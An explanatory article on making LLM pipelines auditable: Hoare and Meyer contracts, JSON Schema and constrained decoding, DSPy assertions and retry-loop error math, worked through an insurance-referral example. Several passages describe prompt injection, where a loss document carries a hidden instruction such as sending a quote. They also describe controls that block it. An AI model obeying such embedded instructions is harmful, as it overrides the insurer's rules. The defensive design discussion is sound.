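# Testing and contract checking for multi-step language model pipelines

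## What is a language model pipeline, and what would make it auditable?

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and returns text. A language model pipeline is a larger program that calls such a model several times, with later calls using the results of earlier ones. Companies build pipelines for work that follows a fixed procedure but has parts that ordinary code handles badly, such as reading letters that arrive in any format. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) mentions deployments in insurance underwriting, which is deciding whom to insure and at what price, at AIG, Allianz and The Baldwin Group. AIG reported that an early rollout cut the time to review business more than fivefold and raised data accuracy from 75% to over 90%.

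When a program of this kind handles an application, someone may later want to know what it did and whether it followed the company's rules. Software engineers use tests, assertions, typed interfaces and contracts to help answer such questions about conventional programs. They developed most of these practices for code that does the same thing each time it runs. A model call may not, so it is an open question how much these practices still help when a program relies partly on model calls.

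### An insurance pipeline

Suppose a business applies for property insurance and submits its loss runs, which are earlier insurers' reports of past claims. The insurer's rule, taken from an example in Kurady and colleagues, is that if losses over the last five years exceed $250,000, an underwriting manager must see the case before anyone quotes a price. The table uses made-up figures to follow one application through the four steps that prepare that decision.

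| Step | What the model does | What the step passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Reads the documents and lists every past loss | Five records: a warehouse fire of $140,000 (twice, from two documents), water damage of $95,000, a theft of $48,000, a broken sign of $600 |
| Merging | Finds records that describe the same loss | Four records, with the fire listed once |
| Materiality | Judges which losses matter to the decision | The same four records: the sign has the label "immaterial", the other three "material" |
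| Referral | Writes a short note on the case | Material losses of $283,000 in five years, so the case and the note go to a manager |

The referral step uses ordinary code to add up the material losses from the last five years and compare the total with $250,000. If the total had been lower, the program would have sent the case on for an automatic quote.

Each row of the table is a step, which consists of a model call and the code that prepares its input and handles its reply. The extraction step's code turns scanned pages into text, puts the text into a prompt, and converts the model's reply into records. This happens at a call site, which *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a location where the program builds a request, calls a model and acts on the reply. One call site can produce many calls. If the extraction code runs once per document, an application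 with six documents produces six calls. One reply can also contain several results, which Weng and colleagues treat separately because the program relies on each for something different. For each loss, the materiality model might return a label, which changes the total, and a reason, which is only for the manager to read.

A trace is the complete ordered record of one run, with every step's inputs, outputs and tool calls. A tool call is a model's request that the program run a function, such as looking up a policy number. The table above would be an incomplete trace because it leaves out the prompts, the documents and the model version.

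### Tests, assertions and oracles

SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the testing chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as running a program on a finite set of cases, chosen from a usually infinite number, to verify that it behaves as expected. A unit test runs one part by itself. For example, a tester could give the merging step two records of the same fire and one of a theft, and check that it returns two records. An integration test runs several parts together to find faults in how they connect. It could check whether the merging step handles dates in the format the extraction step produces.

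ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2018) defines a regression as a degradation in quality. A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check for one. A team that rewords the materiality prompt could rerun eighty old applications and look for labels that have changed.

Tests use inputs that someone picked, usually before release. An assertion is a condition that the program checks on live cases as it runs, with a defined response if the condition is false. For example, after the merging step, the code can assert that the step returned no more records than it received. If it returned more, the program stops and hands the application to a clerk.

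Every test also needs a way to decide whether the result is right, which testers call a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to 1978 and define an oracle as a function from what the tester did and observed to true or false. The function may be partial, with no verdict for some cases, and a probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1. They judge an oracle D by comparing it with an imaginary oracle G that is always right. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)).

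In the insurance example, an oracle can be complete, or nearly complete, without being sound. Suppose the oracle for the extraction step accepts a list of losses when every amount on it occurs somewhere in the documents. A correct list will pass, but so will a list that omits the fire. A list that a clerk had prepared by hand for the same documents would be a better oracle. The materiality step has no formula, so the tester has to ask an experienced underwriter. Barr and colleagues describe the human as the final source of oracle information when specifications and automated methods fall short, and human judgment is costly.

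### Contracts between steps

In some programs the code itself contains conditions that a tester can use as an oracle. The idea goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out a way to prove that a program does what its author intended. The central notation, in its usual modern form, is the Hoare triple:

{P} C {Q}

A Hoare triple states that if P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. It requires only non-negative whole numbers, and its postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y. If y is zero, the loop never ends, but the triple still holds because it applies only to runs that finish.

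Hoare's rule of composition lets proofs about parts add up to a proof about the whole:

If {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q}, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}.

The first command's postcondition is exactly the second command's precondition. Another rule relaxes this requirement, so the postcondition only has to imply the precondition.

In the insurance pipeline, the extraction step's postcondition might be that every record has a date, an amount and a page reference. This satisfies the merging step's precondition, which requires only dates and amounts. The merging step's postcondition must guarantee one record per loss, because the materiality step depends on that, and it must also guarantee that the dates and amounts are intact. The materiality step may have little use for the dates, but the referral step, two steps after merging, needs them to apply a five-year limit and cannot rely on them unless the merging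 step guarantees them.

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) turned preconditions and postconditions into a method for everyday programming. Meyer compares them to the terms of a contract with a Paris courier. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. Each party's obligation is the other's benefit, and the courier owes nothing if the package is over the weight limit. In Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, each routine states its precondition after "require" and its postcondition after "ensure".

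The scheme also settles who is at fault. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine, so someone investigating a bad outcome knows where to look. If a record reaches the merging step without a date, for example, the investigator should look at extraction. Meyer also concluded that once a contract has assigned a condition to one party, the other should not test it again, because redundant checks add complexity and so cause more bugs. He was arguing against "defensive programming", in which every routine checks everything just in case.

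### What changes when a step calls a model

Hoare's paper assumes that one can, in principle, deduce all the properties of a program from its text. Weng and colleagues give three reasons why this fails for a model call. The first is that the code does not determine what the model does. The merging step's source code contains an English instruction to combine records of the same loss, but nobody can deduce from it whether the model will treat "fire, 12 March" and "smoke damage, 13 March" as one event. A new version of the model may answer differently even if the code is unchanged.

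The model's behaviour also varies between runs, so the same application may produce a slightly different list each time. Loss runs come from outside the insurer, and if a sentence in one reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone exploits this weakness deliberately.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) similarly concludes that the classical methods do not transfer directly to systems that run on natural-language instructions, because prompts take the place of types and execution is partly random.

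Under a contract in conventional software, a caller relies on a routine's postcondition without checking it again. Weng and colleagues argue that after a model call, the postcondition holds only where the program checks it, never by construction. Nothing before that check has established the condition, so the check isn't redundant, even though it can look like the defensive programming that Meyer warned against.

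Putting the check inside the step restores much of Hoare's scheme. If code tests each reply against Q and blocks any that fail, Q holds whenever the step finishes normally, so the triple is true of the step as a whole. Some runs will stop at the check, and someone has to decide what happens to them. The method also works only for conditions that code can decide. Code can count the records before and after merging, but whether two merged records describe the same fire is a matter of judgment, so the check cannot guarantee that postcondition.

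Weng and colleagues therefore add a middle part to the contract for a call, between the preconditions and the postconditions, to cover the request itself. For the extraction step, a precondition might be that the file contains readable text. The constraints on the request could be that the prompt lists the required fields and marks the document's text as data. A postcondition could be that the reply parses into records and that every amount in it occurs in the document.

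Other authors loosen the postcondition to suit a component whose output varies. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract specifies a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include a qualified refusal to answer or a handover to a person. The materiality step could then return "needs an underwriter" without breaking its contract. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead attach probabilities to constraints, which they divide into hard and soft. If the preconditions hold, the hard constraints must all hold throughout a session with probability at least p. Soft constraints may be violated by more than a tolerance δ, as long as the system recovers within k turns, again with probability at least p. This definition is workable, but a single run can no longer show that the contract holds, so a tester has to estimate p from many runs.

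Constraints also differ in how firmly the program enforces them. Weng and colleagues examined 496 call sites in 40 open-source systems and distinguished three assurance levels. A rule that the materiality model must never send a quote to a customer can illustrate all three.

- At the prompt-only level, the prompt tells the model not to send quotes, and nothing verifies that it complies. A model error or an injected instruction is enough to break the rule.
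- At the code-checked level, the program inspects each tool call and rejects any that would send a quote. The rule then fails only if the check has a bug.
- At the capability-bound level, the program never gives the model a tool for sending quotes, so it has no means of breaking the rule.

Some constraints cannot move up this scale. For example, an instruction to weigh each loss like a careful underwriter has to stay in the prompt, because code cannot check whether the model followed it.

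### What "auditable" means

A pipeline is auditable if someone who was not present can reconstruct a run, judge it against stated rules, and compare a later version of the pipeline with an earlier one. Auditability is a property of the system. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from auditing, which is the process of examining the evidence, and from accountability, which is the goal of determining compliance and assigning responsibility.

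Reconstructing what a pipeline did requires a detailed trace. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *audit trail* as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from beginning to result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans that the system rejected. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. A log line reading "merging complete, five records in, four out" has the same defect, since it does not show which records the step combined.

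An auditor also has to be able to trust the record. Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they meet this need, starting with logs that anyone can alter unnoticed, then append-only logs, then logs in which each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before, and finally logs with digital signatures. In their tests, checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds.

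In Kurady and colleagues' framework, a run can be judged to comply with a rule, to violate it, or to have a record that cannot settle the matter. A single missing field can make the record insufficient. If the trace omits the dates of losses, for example, nobody can tell from it whether five-year losses exceeded $250,000. The judgment also needs the whole trace because, they argue, a run can break a rule even when no single step determines whether it did.

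*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) extends this from single actions to claims about many. An auditable claim fixes four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. "Our pipeline follows the referral rule" is too vague to check, but the insurer could claim that every application it quoted in March with five-year losses above $250,000 had gone to a manager first, under version 3 of the referral policy. One authenticated exception contradicts the claim. Supporting it is harder because the auditor needs evidence that the records include every application. The pipeline's own log cannot provide that alone, but a separate log from the system that sends out quotes could.

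The law is only beginning to require such records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

To compare versions of a pipeline, the team has to record the model, prompts, code and policy in force with each trace, and keep old inputs to run through the new version. Otherwise, even with good logs of single runs, if referrals fall by a fifth from one quarter to the next, the insurer cannot tell whether the cause was a change in the applicants, a prompt or the model.

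An auditable pipeline can still be wrong. For Hoare, what matters most about a program is that it does what its user wanted, and keeping complete records does not ensure that. Suppose the extraction model reads the water damage figure from the wrong column and reports $59,000 instead of $95,000. The check on amounts passes because $59,000 appears in the document. The total comes to $247,000, and the application goes through to an automatic quote. With a full trace, an auditor can follow the $59,000 back to its page and find the error. A pipeline that kept no records might handle every application correctly, but the insurer could not prove it.

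## What does a typed interface between two steps guarantee?

In conventional code, a function can declare that it takes a date and a number, and the compiler rejects any caller that passes something else. A model returns text, so the merging step has no such protection when it receives losses from the extraction step. Developers usually ask the model to write JSON, a notation for named fields and lists that nearly every programming language can read. They describe the fields they expect in a schema. In JSON Schema, the most common language for this, a schema for the extraction step could look like this:

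```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "losses": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "date":   {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
          "cause":  {"enum": ["fire", "water", "theft", "other"]},
          "amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
          "page":   {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}
        },
        "required": ["date", "cause", "amount", "page"],
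        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    }
  },
  "required": ["losses"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The reply must contain a list of losses. Each loss must have a date, one of four causes, an amount of zero or more and a page number, and nothing else. The amount must be a number, so 95000 is acceptable but the text "$95,000" is not.

### Asking, checking and constraining

A program can put the schema in the prompt and ask the model to follow it. It can also validate the reply in code, rejecting it if it doesn't fit the schema and usually retrying. A third method, constrained decoding, restricts the model as it writes so that it cannot produce a reply that breaks the schema.

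Asking a model in the prompt to follow a schema is unreliable, even with recent models. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, put schemas in the prompts of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models and validated about 4,000 replies. The share that failed ranged from 3.5% for one GPT-5.6 model to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Although the prompt asked for JSON only, Haiku put every first reply inside a markdown code fence, a pair of marker lines for displaying text as code. Removing the fence made only 45% of its fenced replies valid. Most of the rest also had a field that was too long, which the original error message had not mentioned.

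Constrained decoding can prevent such failures, but it does not make validation redundant. Verma points out that JSON Schema cannot express some rules that compare fields. If the extraction schema also had a total field, for example, only separate code could check that the total equals the sum of the amounts.

### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a number or a punctuation mark. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program called the decoder picks one. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe how constrained decoding changes this loop:

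1. Software called a grammar engine translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are acceptable.
2. The engine follows the text written so far through the grammar and works out which tokens could come next.
3. It masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero.
4. The decoder picks from the remaining tokens, the engine updates its position, and the loop repeats until the reply is complete.

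The second step requires the engine to remember what it has already seen. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token of two closing braces, which would end both an inner object and the object around it. The engine has to reject this token if the outer object still lacks a required field, even though a single brace would be fine.

After masking, the decoder rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, the new probability is

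p′(t) = p(t) / Z if the grammar permits t, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total original probability of all permitted tokens. Suppose the extraction model is about to write the amount of the water damage. The correct figure is $95,000, but another column contains $59,000. With made-up probabilities, masking might work like this:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark, which would start a text value | 0.40 | 0 |
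| Dollar sign | 0.15 | 0 |
| 95 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 59 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

Here Z is 0.45. Masking raises the chance of starting the correct number from 27% to 60%, but it also raises the chance of starting the wrong one from 18% to 40%. It cannot favour 95 over 59, because both are valid starts to a number. Without masking, validation would have stopped more than half of the replies, whereas now they all pass. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found this shift in small models, where strictly enforcing a schema produced more valid replies but also moved errors into wrong answers that fit the schema.

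### A valid reply can be false

If the engine enforces the whole schema and the model finishes its reply, the reply will parse, and every field will have the right type and a permitted value. The merging step can then read a date and an amount from each record without crashing. The schema does not guarantee that the amounts are right, that the losses happened, or that the insurer allows an action the model chose.

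The following reply satisfies the schema:

```
{"losses": [
  {"date": "2024-03-12", "cause": "fire",  "amount": 140000, "page": 2},
  {"date": "2024-07-02", "cause": "water", "amount": 59000,  "page": 4},
  {"date": "2025-01-20", "cause": "other", "amount": 12000,  "page": 9}
]}
```

Suppose the file has six pages, the water damage figure is wrong, the third loss is invented, and the $48,000 theft is missing. The losses add up to $211,000 instead of $283,000, so the application would get an automatic quote instead of going to a manager. The schema would accept this list of losses, and would even accept an empty one. The extraction step's check that each amount occurs in the documents would probably catch only the invented loss.

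In tests, models often return wrong values in output that satisfies the schema. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the reply with a reference answer. On ordinary text, the median model satisfied the schema 97.5% of the time, but even the best model got only 83.0% of the values right. On meeting transcripts, the best result was 23.7%. In one case, the correct target market was "15 to 35 years" and a model returned "25 to 35". The true error rates are probably lower, because the scoring counted "USA" as wrong where the reference had "United States" and penalised lists in a different order. In a test of three models on the transcripts, enforcing the schema during generation changed the share of correct values by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

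Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that constrained decoding raised schema validity to 100%, from as low as 78.6%, across five small models and 14 tasks. Two models had written receipt prices as text, and once the decoder forced them to write numbers, the values were all correct. Another task required two function calls, a web search and an email. One model made only the search, and constrained decoding did not fix this because the schema accepted a single call.

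A valid format also does not guarantee that an action is permissible. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that turn customers' requests into orders. With an enforced schema, the small model Gemma-2-2B produced output that matched the schema every time, but only 2.0% of its results were judged correct and 41.7% were judged unsafe acceptances. The strongest model tested, GPT-OSS 120B, also matched the schema every time and got 81.3% right. Some of the errors were orders for products not in the catalogue.

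### Engines that enforce only part of a schema

The guarantee also depends on the grammar engine, because engines differ in which JSON Schema features they support. Geng and colleagues tested six engines on about 10,000 schemas from real software. They recorded how often each engine accepted a schema, and how often it accepted the schema and the model then produced a valid reply. The table shows both figures for two of the schema collections.

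| Engine | Function-call schemas: accepted / valid reply | GitHub schemas with 100–500 fields: accepted / valid reply |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 60% / 41% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 69% / 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% / 89% | 9% / 9% |

OpenAI's engine ran with a different model, so its results are not directly comparable with the others. It rejected most of the complex schemas, but when it accepted a schema, its replies were valid. XGrammar accepted more schemas but enforced them less strictly. On the official JSON Schema test suite, it let through at least one invalid text in 38 of 45 categories of features, compared with one category for Guidance.

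These results date from January 2025, and developers have worked on the engines since. But provider enforcement was still imperfect in the 2026 tests by Singh and colleagues. When they passed the schema to OpenAI for enforcement, 80.8% of GPT-5.4's replies on the meeting transcripts satisfied the schema, down from 86.9% when they didn't.

If an engine rejects a schema, the developer will notice the error, but if it ignores part of the schema, such as the minimum for amounts, it gives no warning. An auditor who reads the schema may then believe that the pipeline has enforced every line. Validating each reply in separate code catches violations of the ignored parts, as well as replies cut off by a length limit.

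### Do format constraints make answers worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reason less well when they have to answer in a set format. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, several models did much worse in JSON mode than in free text. One cause was that GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning could not affect the answer.

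In November 2024, Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, which makes software for structured generation. Kurt showed that the two conditions had used different prompts, and that one of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. When Kurt reran three tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts, structured output scored slightly higher on each: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co) accepted these criticisms but maintained that structure can still hurt performance.

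*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking, using tests of ten models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. In six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. Enforcing JSON caused no trouble for one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, but enforcing XML lowered its accuracy in mathematics by 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

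Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking does no harm at all if the comparison is fair. Let y* be the correct answer, and let Z* be the product of the values of Z at each token along the way to it. With the same prompt and the same prior reasoning, the probability of the correct answer under constrained decoding is

P′(y*) = P(y*) / Z*.

Z* cannot exceed 1, so the correct answer cannot become less likely if the schema permits it. In experiments on eleven models, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation with the same prompt. Narrow types helped most, with gains of up to 17.4% from limiting the answer to exactly four letters in the last-letter puzzle, or eight in a longer version.

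The two papers may disagree about masking partly because they score differently. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning, so they tried to recover the answer even when a reply did not parse. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program could not extract it. Nguyen and colleagues' scoring is closer to what happens in a pipeline, where the next step cannot use a reply that doesn't parse. The proof also assumes the reasoning is fixed, so it does not cover a format that changes how the model reasons.

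Letting the model reason before it has to follow a format avoids much of the loss. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format in a second call. Compared with a single formatted reply, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but used about twice as many tokens. The insurer would also have to log and check the extra call, because the model can make mistakes in the conversion. Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects on simple extraction, so the materiality step, which calls for judgment, would probably benefit more than the extraction step.

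### Types that narrow the model's task

A schema can also determine how much of the work the model does. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared three ways to answer questions about source code with Joern, a tool that turns a program into a searchable graph. A typical question was how a user's input reaches a database call.

In the first design, the model wrote a query in Joern's own language. In the second, it filled in a JSON form, which ordinary code turned into a query. The third was an agent that could call five analysis tools over up to ten rounds before writing an answer. With the model Qwen 2.5 72B, the JSON design matched the correct results in 58.3% of runs, the direct-query design in 43.3% and the agent in 25.0%.

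The form offered five types of query, ten possible output columns and three kinds of endpoint for tracing data. The model still had to work out what the user wanted and which names in the code were relevant, but it did not have to write Joern's unusual syntax. The program validated the form after generation and allowed up to three attempts; it did not use constrained decoding. Two smaller models often failed to fill in the form properly, and only 65.0% and 53.3% of their runs produced a working query.

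The comparison does not show that the narrow types caused the improvement. Narasimhan wrote both the 20 test questions and the code that turned forms into queries, and that code covered every question. The second design therefore had built-in expert knowledge that the others lacked. An agent that could call the same code as a tool would have made a fairer comparison. The scoring also put the agent at a disadvantage by comparing its written answer with Joern's raw output, although more lenient matching raised its score only to 35.0%. The models date from 2024, so the agent's result is a poor guide to how newer models use tools. Narasimhan suggests that the form helped by making the task more like classification than writing code, but acknowledges that the experiment did not isolate this effect.

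### Types that remove options

Narrow types can also make some mistakes impossible. Suppose the insurer lets the materiality model choose a follow-up action, and the schema allows only "none", "request_document" and "ask_underwriter". With constrained decoding, the model cannot write "send_quote" in that field, even if a loss run contains a hidden instruction to do so. If the program acts only on this field of the reply, the rule against sending quotes is capability-bound, the strongest of the three assurance levels. The hidden instruction could still cause the model to choose "none" when it should have chosen "ask_underwriter". A fixed list also leaves less room than free text to convey anything beyond the field's declared meaning.

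The program can write a new schema for each application. For a six-page file, it can set the maximum page number to 6, which would have ruled out the invented loss on page 9. It can also give each merged loss an identifier and let the materiality model label only those losses. The model then cannot refer to a loss that isn't on the list, although it can still mislabel a real one.

Restricting the choices may also improve accuracy. When Tam and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to choose among 49 diagnoses, it did considerably better in JSON mode than in free text. They suggest this was because JSON mode limited the possible answers.

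A type that is too narrow can exclude the right answer. One of Verma's schemas required identifiers to start with a lower-case letter. For an entity whose name was a street address, a model returned "888_7th_avenue", which matched the name but was invalid. Cao and colleagues studied models that fill in many positions of a text at once. They found that earlier exact decoders for these models forced the fields into a fixed order. Allowing any order raised one model's accuracy on a function-calling benchmark from 37.27% to 81.56%.

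Required fields carry a similar risk. The extraction schema requires a date for every loss, so if a document gives none, constrained decoding forces the model to either invent a date or omit the loss. In Chavan's email task, one small model filled the required body text with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The insurer could allow the date field to be empty, but then the merging step could not rely on every record having a date, and the program would have to send undated losses to a clerk.

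## How do runtime assertions and retries work, and how much do they help?

Some conditions need an assertion because a schema cannot express them, such as the requirement that the merging step return no more records than it received. Conventional software usually stops when an assertion fails, because the same code would fail on the same input again. A model may answer differently the second time, so many pipelines call it again, often with an explanation of what was wrong.

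### Assert and Suggest

Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy Assertions*, added this to DSPy, a framework for writing pipelines as Python programs. After a model call, the developer writes a condition and an error message, using `Assert` for conditions that must hold and `Suggest` for conditions that are only desirable. If R is the maximum number of retries, the rules are:

| Condition | Retries so far | `Assert` | `Suggest` |
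|---|---|---|---|
| True | Any number | Reset the count and continue | Reset the count and continue |
| False | Fewer than R | Retry | Retry |
| False | R | Stop with an error | Log a warning, reset the count and continue |

Before a retry, the program adds the rejected output and the error message to the prompt. In an example from DSPy's documentation, a model wrote a search query over the 100-character limit. The second prompt included that query and an instruction to keep it short, and the model shortened "Royal Shakespeare Company" to "RSC". By default, DSPy retried the last model call before the assertion up to twice, but the developer could choose an earlier call. In the insurance pipeline, a failed check after merging could send the program back to extraction.

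### What the experiments found

Singhvi and colleagues tested assertions with GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tasks based on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Each test used 500 questions. The programs used `Suggest` throughout, so they continued even when an output still failed after the last retry. The table shows results for the same programs with and without assertions, as percentages.

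| Task | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question after two searches | Conditions met | 66.2 | 88.0 |
| | Correct answers | 41.6 | 43.0 |
| Write a paragraph with citations | Citations that support the text | 78.8 | 90.8 |
| | Correct answer included | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| Write quiz choices | Well-formed JSON | 37.6 | 98.8 |
| | Correct answer included | 34.8 | 76.6 |
| Write a tweet | No hashtags | 19.8 | 67.6 |
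| | Correct answer included | 46.0 | 41.0 |
| | Faithful to the sources | 79.0 | 70.4 |

The assertions were good at getting the model to meet the conditions they tested, but helped much less with other things. In the first task, they checked that each search query was short and differed from earlier ones. The model met these conditions far more often, but this produced only seven more correct answers in 500.

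The quiz task improved most. Its overall validity score rose from 30.5% to 70.5%, but that score was built from the same three conditions the program was enforcing. When DSPy instead searched for good worked examples to put in the prompt, with no assertions, every quiz was well-formed and validity reached 81.7%. Using assertions both to select the examples and during the run raised validity to 87.2%. Constrained decoding is now usually a simpler way to enforce format alone.

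In the tweet task, two measures got worse even though the program had a condition for each. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that the conditions conflicted, so that fixing one undid another. The program in their paper also probably has a bug. It asks a model whether the tweet is faithful to its sources, but passes the text "N/A" where the sources should be. If the experiments used the same code, that check could not have worked properly.

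### Refine and BestOfN

DSPy no longer supports assertions. Its *Output Refinement* page lists `BestOfN` and `Refine` as the replacements as of version 2.6. Both use a developer-written scoring function and a threshold for success. `BestOfN` runs a module (a part of the program with one or more model calls) up to N times. It returns the first output that reaches the threshold, or the highest-scoring one if none does.

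`Refine` also gives feedback between attempts. After a failure, it sends a model the module's code, the inputs and outputs, the score, the threshold and the source code of the scoring function. The model writes advice, which the next attempt receives as a hint.

According to its source code, `Refine` returns the best output without indicating whether that output reached the threshold, so a developer who wants the pipeline to stop on failure has to run the check again. It also adds only the best attempt to DSPy's trace of the run, omitting the rejected attempts and any model calls made by the scoring function. Unless the developer logs these separately, an auditor can't tell whether an output passed on the first attempt or the fifth.

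### What a retry loop can achieve

Suppose the extraction step produces a wrong output with probability e. The check catches a wrong output with probability d, and mistakenly rejects a good one with probability f. An attempt can then end in acceptance in two ways:

- The output is wrong and the check misses it, with probability e(1 − d).
- The output is right and the check accepts it, with probability (1 − e)(1 − f).

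The total probability of acceptance is a = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f), and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

w = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

With e = 0.10, d = 0.80 and f = 0.05, the two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.855. The step therefore completes 87.5% of the time, and about 2.3% of the accepted outputs (0.02 / 0.875) are wrong, compared with 10% without a check.

Now let the program make up to n attempts, each independent and with the same probabilities. It reaches attempt k only if it rejected all the earlier ones, which has probability (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding up the attempts gives

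P(an output is accepted) = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

P(a wrong output is accepted) = [e(1 − d) / a] × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ].

Dividing the second by the first gives e(1 − d) / a, which is w again. The number of attempts cancels out. For 10,000 applications, the expected results are:

| Maximum attempts | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Never accepted | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,550 | 200 | 1,250 | 2.3% |
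| 2 | 9,619 | 225 | 156 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 9,752 | 228 | 20 | 2.3% |

Three attempts raise completion from 87.5% to 99.8%, which saves clerks a lot of work. But an accepted output is no more likely to be correct, and the number of wrong outputs accepted rises slightly. To lower the 2.3% share of accepted outputs that are wrong, the insurer needs a better model or a better check. If the check caught 90% of errors instead of 80%, the share would fall to 1.2%. These figures are for a single step, and later steps can add more errors.

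### Hard cases

The calculation assumes that every application is equally difficult. If some are harder, retries help less than it predicts, because the hard ones are more likely to need them. For example, the model might get 4% of extractions wrong on nine-tenths of the applications and 64% wrong on the remaining tenth, which are poor scans. The average error rate is still 10%, and the check is as good as before.

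Of the outputs accepted on the first attempt, 2.3% are wrong, as in the simple case. The share rises to 8.1% for outputs accepted on the second attempt and 19.7% for those accepted on the third. Over all three attempts, 3.1% of accepted outputs are wrong. An auditor would therefore want the trace to record how many attempts each output took, and the insurer might send anything accepted on the third attempt to a clerk.

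*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this effect in programming problems. The study accepted solutions that passed the small set of unit tests in the HumanEval benchmark, then used a much larger set to check whether they were correct. The share of wrong solutions among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy problems within a few tries, and the remaining problems were more likely to produce a wrong solution that passed.

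The number of attempts worth making also depends on the penalty for accepting a wrong solution. In the same study, a correct solution was worth 1, a wrong one that passed carried a penalty of some multiple of that, and giving up scored 0. With a penalty of 4, the best maximum was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computation. If the penalty is high enough, it is best not to use the model at all. In the insurance example, a third attempt is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong extraction is less than about four times the value of a correct one.

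Weaker models also had more wrong solutions among those that passed the check. Some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of retries. These were older models, and for some the error rate rose only slowly with more attempts. But the limit in the formula applies whenever the check sometimes accepts wrong outputs, whatever the model's age.

A count of completed tasks can hide cases where a check accepted a wrong answer. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulated imperfect checks under a limited budget of attempts. With one retry strategy, these mistaken acceptances increased the number of problems solved at intermediate budgets, because they kept the program from using more attempts on hard problems.

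### Failing closed and failing open

When the attempts run out, the program can fail closed (block the output) or fail open (let it through). `Assert` fails closed, while `Suggest`, `BestOfN` and `Refine` fail open unless the developer adds another check.

In the example with poor scans, 1.5% of applications fail all three attempts. About 95% of their final outputs are wrong, because most come from poor scans and the check has just rejected them. If the program fails closed, a clerk handles these cases. If it fails open and sends the last output to the merging step, 4.6% of all outputs that reach that step are wrong, compared with 3.1% when it fails closed. With only one attempt, a check that fails open logs a warning but doesn't change the error rate.

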